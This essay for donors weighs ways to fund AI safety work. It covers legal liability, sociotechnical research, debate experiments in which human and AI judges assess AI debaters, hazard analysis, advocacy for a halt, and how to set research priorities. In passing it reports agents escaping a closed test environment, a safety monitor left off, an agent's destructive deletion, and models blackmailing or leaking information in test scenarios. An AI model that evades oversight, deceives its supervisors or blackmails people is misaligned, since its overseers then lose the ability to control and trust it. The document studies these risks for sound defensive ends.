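Some donors to technical safety research also fund this work. The Hebrew University laboratory behind the copyright test receives money from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as well as the Israel Science Foundation. Two nonprofits, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supported Trout's research. Because legal scholars need little computing power, a modest grant could noticeably enlarge the field.

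### Slow courts, borders and bad rules

The lawsuits against OpenAI support the objection that law is too slow. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o by the time the judge let both cases over the Adams and Soelberg deaths continue. Appeals courts may not settle the main questions until near the end of the decade. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal system will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

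Slow rulings can still change behaviour quickly if companies expect to lose. Insurers rewrote their policies before courts had decided the main cases. General duties such as negligence also apply to new technology without a new statute. The objection that law is too slow is much stronger for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo them. Catastrophes need rules that apply in advance, such as O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that the most sensitive AI agents in government be proven to follow the law before they are used.

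National borders only partly limit these rules, because a country with a large market can set conditions for every company that sells there, including foreign ones. It has much less control over a model that anyone can download, or over a foreign government's own systems. International agreements are the main legal answer to those problems, but they will work only if inspections are effective.

Rules written too early may also lock in bad methods. If a legislature had required companies to monitor their models' written reasoning, companies might now be spending money on a method that is becoming less informative, and regulators might treat that monitoring as proof of safety. A law can avoid this by requiring a result, such as catching agents that leave their test environment, and letting companies choose the method. But regulators then need a reliable way to measure the result. Where they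 have none, a legislature can let an agency approve methods for only a year or two at a time. Every renewal would give companies another chance to lobby for weaker rules, so the agency would need its own technical staff to judge their claims.

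## The case for social science, ethics and safety engineering

A company can test a model carefully, obey every law about testing and still cause serious harm, because harm also depends on who uses the model and what the people around it do. Researchers who stress this point call AI systems sociotechnical, meaning that the technology depends on people, organisations and rules to work. They want psychologists, ethicists and safety engineers to help choose the research questions, instead of commenting on a system once it is finished.

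The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made this case in *Science* in 2023. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* summarises their view that the usual technical agenda cannot settle what AI companies should answer for, or how to govern a technology that may transform society. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that Lazar argued at a Stanford workshop in November 2023 for combining technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

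In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a plan for testing at three layers. For misinformation, a test of capability measures how often a model makes false statements. A test of human interaction measures whether people believe those statements in a real setting, for example when the product labels them as AI-generated. A study of systemic impact examines whether wide use of the model lowers trust in the news. When the team collected the tests that existed in October 2023, most measured capability, and even those had gaps. For instance, 60 of the 83 tests of how models represent social groups covered only text.

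That survey is three years old and predates most of today's agents. Developers have since begun to study real use. OpenAI, for example, has compared its models' behaviour in tests and in practice. The gap may be smaller now, although nobody seems to have repeated the count.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that equating AI safety with preventing human extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers about extinction. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making technology reliable.

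The size of the largest group partly reflects the review's search for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", since statisticians use "robust" for any method that copes with messy data. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints, where much of the research on advanced AI appears. The review is good evidence that many engineers already do work that can fairly be called safety research, but it doesn't show whether they need more money. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) is more useful to donors because it argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, which means they don't first have to decide what belongs to the field.

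### People as judges of AI

Psychologists have the clearest claim to a place in technical research. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better, so if an answer fools the judges, training rewards the model for fooling them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that machine-learning researchers were not equipped to study this problem because it requires careful experiments on people. Such errors are already visible in models, which often tell users what they want to hear, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*.

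Irving and Askell focused on a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and training rewards the one that a human judge picks as the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge could supervise systems that know far more than the judge does. But Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct a judge's mistakes only if the judge was above some threshold of ability, and would amplify them otherwise. Nobody knew whether most people were above that threshold.

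AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson acting as judge, and one of the experts lied. The judge believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest expert never noticed and so never corrected. A proof about ideal debaters would not reveal this kind of flaw. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions.

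Researchers can now run the experiment with real AI debaters. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about Covid-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technical topics that few of them would know, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which could be wrong.

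| Experiment | What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | a debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain of 16 points in the third row looks better than it is. With two statements to choose from, a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about one time in eleven. A larger sample, which adds the people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, is more convincing. They were right about 61% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but still a poor success rate for anyone supervising a dangerous system.

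Some of the other results are directly relevant to how a company should organise its judges. When Carro and colleagues sorted people's answers into small groups and took a vote, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right three-quarters of the time, but they made only about a quarter of the judgements.

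Using a cheap AI model as the judge, which a developer might prefer, worked badly. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, and most of the other models showed no clear change. The stronger AI judges were usually right before they read the debate, which left debate less room to improve their accuracy than it had with people.

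An adviser who is wrong half the time is also an unrealistic comparison, since people normally consult a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions and access to a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Both results are possible because a gain of nine points on the quarter of questions that the model got wrong would be cancelled by a loss of three points on the rest. A supervisor trying to catch a rare disaster might accept that loss in order to catch more of the model's errors.

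In a second study, people who checked the model's answers by searching online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A company that asks its staff to verify an AI system's work this way may increase their confidence more than their accuracy.

These experiments are cheap. Paying 507 participants £5 each would cost about £2,500, plus salaries and the AI models. Even so, Voudouris and colleagues consider cognitive science to have had limited influence on frontier AI. Studies involving human data made up about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023, according to *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, but possibly few of them concerned how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

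### Whose values?

Even perfect judges would disagree with one another, so someone has to decide whose judgements a model learns from. Ethicists and political philosophers have long studied such decisions. The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also worked out a mathematical reason to care about them, which Hadfield-Menell presented at the Stanford workshop.

Suppose a developer can improve an app's speed, its accuracy or its usefulness to blind people, and has limited effort to divide among them. The score used in training counts only speed and accuracy. Moving effort away from blind users then raises the score, so a powerful enough training process keeps moving it until none is left. Blind users end up worse off than before, rather than just missing the improvements. The argument assumes that the three goals are independent. If changes that help blind people also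 make the app more accurate, the process may keep some of them.

Valenzuela and Harding describe two attempts to involve more people in writing rules for AI models. Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussion groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos, and turned what they said into rules for a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, to propose rules and vote on one another's. Both sets of rules differed from those developers had written. Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased.

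The hard part is deciding what to do when people disagree. Anthropic's project kept only rules with enough support, and someone at the workshop objected that this favours the majority. A rule that 90% of people like will pass even if the other 10% all belong to one religious minority and find it intolerable. A developer could instead require a majority within each group, but must then choose the groups, and workshop participants questioned STELA's choice. Training a separate model for each group avoids the vote, but does not help when one group's model affects another group.

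Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system facing such a disagreement should find an action acceptable to both sides, or wait while people deliberate. This is sensible for an irreversible decision, but it fails where waiting favors one side, as when a moderation system leaves up a post that half its users want removed.

A philosopher can show a developer what each procedure commits it to and who loses under it, but cannot remove these conflicts. Companies led both projects, and even the speakers who presented STELA acknowledged doubts about whether private companies should run such procedures. A donor could pay an independent body to run them instead, although no company would have to adopt the results.

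### A hazard analysis of one clinic

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, observed that accidents in complex systems often happen even though every part works as designed. With older safety engineering methods, engineers examine each part separately to find how it could break. With hers, they start with the accident and work back through all the people and machines that could have prevented it. The clinic below is invented, but the analysis follows her steps.

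The clinic uses an AI system to sort messages from patients. It marks about 40 a day as urgent, and a nurse is supposed to phone those patients within an hour. The analyst first names the loss to prevent, a patient's death or serious injury, and then the hazard, a condition that could lead to that loss. Here the hazard is an urgent message that nobody reads for more than an hour.

The next step is to draw a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set the nurses' shifts. The AI system sets the order of the nurse's list and sends each urgent patient an automatic reply saying a nurse will phone. The nurse phones the patients, who decide whether to wait for the call or go to hospital. Managers receive a daily report of the average waiting time.

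The analyst asks how each action in the diagram could be dangerous. Someone might fail to do it, do it when they shouldn't, do it at the wrong time, or do it for too short or too long a time. A late phone call is dangerous. The automatic reply is dangerous if no call follows, because the patient may stay at home waiting for one.

Finally, the analyst looks for ways this could happen. Suppose the day nurse leaves at six and the evening nurse works from a different list. At 5.55 a man writes that he has chest pain. The AI system correctly marks his message as urgent and sends the reply, but nobody opens the message until eight the next morning. The other 39 urgent patients waited ten minutes each, so the managers' report shows an average wait of 31 minutes, which looks fine.

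This message would count as a success in every test of the model. A more accurate model would not have helped the man, and could have made things worse if managers had cut the evening staff because the sorting worked so well. The clinic should give both shifts the same list and sound an alarm when an urgent message stays unopened for 15 minutes. It should also report the longest wait instead of the average, and tell patients when to stop waiting and call an ambulance.

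Leveson's method produces a list of possible accidents but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. An analyst who has never watched a shift change could also miss accidents that can happen during one, so the work needs both engineers and people who study workplaces.

Others have proposed similar exercises for AI. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) notes that red teams in other fields often expose weaknesses in an organisation, whereas AI red teams mostly type prompts into a model. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that policymakers first map the technical and organisational parts that contribute to a harm, using AI-generated sexual images of real people as its example. The Hugging Face breach would be another good case, because people doing a hazard analysis would have asked who could start a test without OpenAI's monitor and who would notice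 that the monitor was off.

### Twenty small grants

The British government has paid for some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 systemic safety grants of up to £200,000 each, for research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is designing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The research centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator is studying AI in high-hazard industries. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads a project on what workplaces need to counter systemic risks. The roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford, are working on how an AI system should handle hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good.

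Even in this sociotechnical programme, seven or eight of the 20 projects appear from their titles to be mainly computer science, such as one on running AI models confidentially.

The 20 grants cost at most £4 million in total. According to the UK government, the Alignment Project has £27 million, and its individual grants could reach £1 million. More than 300 teams applied for the 20 grants, and outside reviewers shortlisted 82. Funding the other 62 at the maximum of £200,000 each would have cost £12.4 million. Some of those 62 were probably weak, because the expert panel compared the proposals in detail only after the shortlisting. But a donor who wants to support this kind of research could evidently find proposals quickly.

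### Can engineers use the advice?

Many engineers doubt that ethics research is useful for AI safety. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, and they report the complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. The complaint is fair to much of the writing on AI ethics, because a programmer told to build a just system cannot tell when the job is done.

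This criticism is much less fair to the work described above. A confidence-weighted vote takes only a few lines of code, and Anthropic trained a working model on the public's rules. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* sets out many more practical questions. For example, a person who audits the actions of AI agents will see almost only harmless ones, and people find it hard to stay alert for rare events. A psychologist could plant known attacks among the harmless actions, count how many the auditor misses, and test whether shorter shifts reduce that number.

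Much of the remaining advice is for people who don't train models. The clinic's managers decide whether to adopt the alarm and the shared list, and they may ignore both for the same reasons that companies leave safety methods unused. Hazard analysis can show that an alarm is missing, but an inspector or an insurer may have to insist on one.

### Will it matter for far more capable systems?

The more serious objection is that we can learn little from today's harms about systems much more capable than people. A clinic can rely on its AI system not to look for a way around the alarm. But a system that tried to avoid oversight might find routes no analyst had thought of, as the agents in OpenAI's test did when they found a way out of a closed environment.

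Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reply that the same technical problems recur in present and future systems, so dividing the field by date makes little sense. This is true of some problems, but research on noisy data, their largest category, will probably do little to stop a system that deliberately deceives its supervisors.

A better defense of hazard analysis is that an analyst can treat the AI system as one more participant that might do the wrong thing at any point, for any reason, and look for places where a single bad action, like the deletion at PocketOS, is enough to cause the loss. Fixing those places is worthwhile because it removes the easy routes to disaster, but it does not ensure safety against a system that understands the diagram better than the analyst does.

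The experiments on judges were designed with more capable systems in mind, and some of their findings are discouraging. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people knowing some answers that the model did not, and that part shrinks as models improve. They also cite an experiment in which judges agreed more often with a stronger AI adviser and became less accurate as a result.

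A single result of this kind goes out of date quickly. Newer models have already overtaken the Claude Opus 4.5 debaters that persuaded Carro's judges. A developer needs to know how fast human judgement worsens as debaters improve, and at what point debate stops helping. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with the same kinds of questions and judges on each new generation of models. A company has little reason to publish a series of results showing that its customers are becoming easier to fool, so this research would be a good use of a donor's money.

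## The case for buying something other than safety research

Under every proposal so far, the next grant would go to some kind of research. Some donors would rather pay for campaigns to slow AI development, because they doubt that safety research can catch up if development continues at its current pace. Others expect prevention to fail sometimes and would pay to prepare society for those failures.

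### Why MIRI changed course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known convert to slowing down AI development. Nate Soares, now its president, said that a research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by 2020. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and it gave two main reasons in its 2024 strategy update. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen. A *TIME* article by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a worldwide ban on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

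MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than anything else it knew of. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If they won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

Whether it makes sense to fund a delay instead of safety research depends on how far researchers are from a solution. Suppose that making a very capable system safe would take five years of work at the field's present rate, and that such a system will arrive in four. A one-year delay would be enough. So would 25% more research, or about 150 people added to the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count, if the newcomers were as productive as everyone else. Hiring 150 people looks much easier than delaying every AI company in the world by a year. But if the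 problem would take fifty years, 25% more research would still leave 45 years of work at the present rate, and only a very long halt would help. MIRI's position is close to the second case, so in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) it hopes for a halt lasting "a very long time".

One reader of the strategy update replied that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong idea about absolute rest, and then special relativity arrived quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment needs fifty years of work, but it isn't evidence that five years would be enough.

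The strongest reply to MIRI is that a delay achieves little unless researchers use it. In the example, four extra years with no research produce no progress. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical research, but Soares and Yudkowsky think people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before attempting alignment. A donor who finds that plan implausible needs to fund both the campaign for a delay and research during it.

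Safety research may also depend on slowing AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research consists of measuring risks, which is far less useful if nobody can hold back when the results are bad.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

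Some critics go further and argue that safety research itself speeds up AI progress. A safety result has spillover when it also makes AI systems more capable. Training on human judgements, now a standard commercial method, clearly has a lot of spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* why this was predictable. Users prefer smarter answers, so a model that learns from their preferences about summaries and code also learns to write better ones.

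Anomaly detection has much less spillover. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest X-rays, and someone gives it an X-ray of a knee. A detector flags the image as unlike anything in the training data and alerts a radiologist. This prevents a mistake without making the system any better at reading chest X-rays.

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure both effects and try to improve the ratio of safety to capability. Suppose preference training raises a safety score by 10 points and a capability score by 8, while the anomaly detector raises them by 4 and 0.1. The ratios are 1.25 and 40, so the detector looks far better despite its smaller safety gain.

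They also want safety research to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would. If each point of capability normally brings one point of safety, 8 of the 10 safety points from preference training would have come with any equally large advance in capability. Subtracting those 8 leaves 2 points for preference training, compared with 3.9 for the detector. This subtraction is a better guide than the ratio, which becomes infinite for a method that adds almost nothing to safety and nothing to capability. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that the hospital could start using its system a year sooner because the detector makes it seem safe.

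In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, measure something other than capability. They used the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning to calculate a single capability score for each model, based on the combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

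| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts that people write to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
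| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They could not predict which ones from verbal arguments, so they recommend that every new benchmark report its correlation with capability.

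The choice of formula alone can determine how closely a measure of whether a model's confidence is justified tracks its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of this kind, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. It sums both how far the model's stated confidence is from its real success rate and how uncertain its answers are even when that confidence is right. An accurate model automatically does well on the second part. When Ren and colleagues measured only the first part, the correlation fell to 0.20.

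A company can therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A donor also has little reason to pay for an improvement that larger models will bring anyway. But these results show only that more capable models do better on many safety tests, not that safety research speeds up AI. To test the critics' charge, someone would have to measure a model's capability before and after applying a safety method to it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. The history of preference training is better evidence for the charge than any of these correlations.

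Later benchmarks, which test what models do more than what they know, mostly show a weak link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between how safely models behave and how highly users rate them. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

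*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks (correlation 0.60) but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 for avoiding such behaviour). With 40 models instead of 21, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, and it is unclear from the data whether the link really weakened. Small samples are a problem throughout this research. Two safety tests that seemed to conflict among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, were unrelated among 18. Ren's sample is also small, with 26 models, all of them now old.

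If models don't become safer just by becoming more capable, somebody has to work deliberately on their behaviour. The newer results therefore strengthen the case for safety research, provided donors choose projects with little spillover.

### Research or political advocacy

In 2026 donors began to argue over whether to fund research or advocacy. Those who favour advocacy point out that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest safety group legally allowed to lobby without limit spent $310,000. An ordinary American charity may do only a little lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. A "social welfare" organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations avoid funding such groups.

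The lost deduction makes lobbying more expensive. Under the 2026 federal rules, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $975,000 at a rate of 35%, so the gift costs about $659,000. For the same cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $659,000. A dollar of lobbying therefore has to do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar of research to match the research gift. Advocates think it easily does, because companies can ignore research findings but have to obey a law.

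The claim that advocacy is short of money is already out of date. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the group $20 million but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Its individual employees are less restricted, and five of them gave Public First a total of $2.2 million, Mission Local reports, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two political networks, one supporting AI-friendly candidates and the other Donald Trump.

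Campaigns for a halt are a different cause from campaigns for safeguards, and they have much less money. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) explains one donor's choice to fund advocacy for a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. MIRI, which wants something similar, raised $3.4 million in its 2025 fundraiser against a goal of $6 million. It then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together these sums would cover about two years at the $8 million it expected to spend in 2026, so a smaller group with the same aim would now need additional money more than MIRI does.

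The effects of advocacy are hard to judge. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Members of Congress told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the book had affected their thinking, but MIRI (2025) acknowledges that it is not yet clear how much action will follow. The effects of research are also hard to judge, though a researcher can at least check whether a method works on a model.

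Advocates also need someone to produce evidence. Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, dissented from the change of course in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought government advisers and company leaders needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones, and that regulators lacked good ways to measure safety. MIRI's plans partly support her view. Its governance team wants to know how an inspector could verify what computer chips are doing. For 2026, the institute budgeted $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance, and $3.2 million for outreach. A campaign for a treaty that nobody knows how to enforce would probably fail even if it persuaded the public.

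### Preparing for failures

Societal resilience has a broader appeal than a halt, since a donor can support it without believing that AI will soon surpass people. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a formula from safety engineering:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

Risk depends on how hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. At a chemical plant, safer chemicals reduce the hazard, building far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. Most research on AI models aims to reduce the hazard. Resilience measures reduce exposure or vulnerability, so they can help even if one company's model or safeguard fails.

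In biology, the main defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, and having masks and vaccines ready. If infections double every four days, sewage testing that finds an outbreak 12 days sooner finds it at one-eighth of the size. This holds whether the pathogen came from a terrorist using a chatbot, a laboratory accident or nature, so the money does some good even if AI never contributes to an attack.

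AI helps both defenders and attackers find security flaws, and a fix works only once someone installs it. Anthropic has the staff to fix thousands of flaws in its own systems, but a small hospital or water company may not. A donor could pay for engineers to install updates and keep backups out of an attacker's reach. Incident response covers who can shut a system down, whom they must warn and how they restore the service. A company that has rehearsed a recovery should recover faster than PocketOS, which was offline for 30 hours.

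The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They doubt that anyone can keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for long, and warn that trying would concentrate power in a few companies. They also think the best defences are often outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

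Slow adoption would give society time to adjust, but it would also delay defences. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to approve new software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a technology, and that they may not speed up when AI begins to automate AI research. Resilience is therefore worth funding early, even for people who think the comparison with electricity understates the danger.

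The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If the foundation split its planned $1 billion for 2026 evenly among its four programmes, and the resilience programme split its share evenly among these subjects, biosecurity and cybersecurity would together receive about $125 million, which is a lot of money for these defences. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, and resilience, unlike a halt, doesn't require OpenAI to delay anything, so other donors should be careful not to treat the foundation's priorities as neutral.

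Many of these defences also involve research. The Singapore Consensus includes societal resilience in its agenda for technical research, and a city can't test sewage for an engineered pathogen until somebody discovers how to recognise it. Defenders who use AI also depend on safety research to make their own systems follow instructions. But buying masks, installing updates and rehearsing recoveries mostly apply what people already know. They need money from health services, companies and governments on a scale AI safety donors could not match, so a donor may do more by paying for a trial that shows a city or a hospital what works.

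Resilience helps least if people lose control of a very powerful AI system. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that people's ability to cope may then be zero, and since the risk formula divides by that ability, the risk would be limitless. Backups and vaccines would still help against a weaker system that escaped, or give people more time to respond to a stronger one. They can't replace research on keeping such systems under control, or a decision not to build them.

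## Where are the gaps, and how would one know?

A donor who is partly convinced by several of these cases still has to choose between them. A research gap is a question that gets less work than its importance and the chance of progress justify. Nobody can observe a gap directly, since a topic with ten researchers may need a hundred more or may not justify having any.

### A formula for priorities

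Donors influenced by effective altruism often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Each of these is a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentages cancel. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million doubles the resources of a topic that has $1 million, but adds only 1% to those of a topic that has $100 million. If tractability stays the same as a field grows, each doubling of its resources solves the same share of the problem but costs twice as much as the one before.

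Suppose a donor is choosing between research on training models not to deceive people and research on how to investigate AI accidents. In this invented example, completely solving deception would do $20 billion worth of good, and completely solving accident investigation would do $2 billion. Deception research already gets $200 million a year, accident research gets $4 million, and the two are equally tractable.

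| | Deception | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | $200 million | $20 million |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $100,000 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Good done by an extra $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

An extra dollar does $5 worth of good in deception research and $25 in accident research, although deception is ten times as important.

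Now suppose the donor discovers that AI companies already spend $36 million a year on the same accident research without announcing it. The topic's real budget is then $40 million, so an extra $100,000 increases it by only 0.25% and does $250,000 worth of good. That is $2.50 per dollar, half of what deception research achieves. Donors can easily overlook such spending, as the table of grants showed for interpretability.

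### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a little money buys a little progress, but some projects achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size. If a tamper-proof device for storing a model's parameters costs $50 million to develop, spending only $49 million protects nothing. A donor with $1 million should contribute only if others are likely to pay the rest, and should judge the project by its total benefit and total cost.

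Evaluating each topic separately can miss gaps, because some topics are worth much more together. Suppose a reliable test for deception would do $3 million worth of good by itself, because only careful companies would use it. A law requiring such tests would do $1 million worth of good without a reliable test. Together they would do $20 million worth. If each costs $5 million, a donor who evaluates them one at a time will reject both, even though the pair is worth twice its price. Two monitors that catch the same failures are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because the second adds very little.

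Finally, a topic may be neglected for a good reason. Few teams still try to map a whole neural network, because capable researchers tried and were disappointed. The formula can account for this through a low tractability score, but tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, while neglectedness can be estimated by counting papers or grants. People who use the formula are therefore likely to rely too much on neglectedness. It helps to ask why a topic is neglected. A topic that companies avoid because the results might embarrass them is probably a better use of funding than one that researchers abandoned after years without progress.

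### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed ranking of technical topics so far, covering 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew. For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). For tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two averages to get its "promise" score.

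| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
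| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |
| 44 | Controlling access to model parameters | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 54 | Proving mathematically that AI systems are safe | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 76 | Studying how training algorithms find solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The exact ranks mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third. The high scores for monitoring agents and for detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities are more reliable, since they come from 9 and 16 people respectively, who largely agreed.

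Nine of the top 15 areas involve testing, detection or monitoring, while theory scored poorly. The question about tractability partly explains this, because theorists can rarely promise measurable progress in two years. That question also put projects that have to be large at a disadvantage. Controlling access to model parameters got one of the highest scores for importance, but $10 million may be too little to achieve much there.

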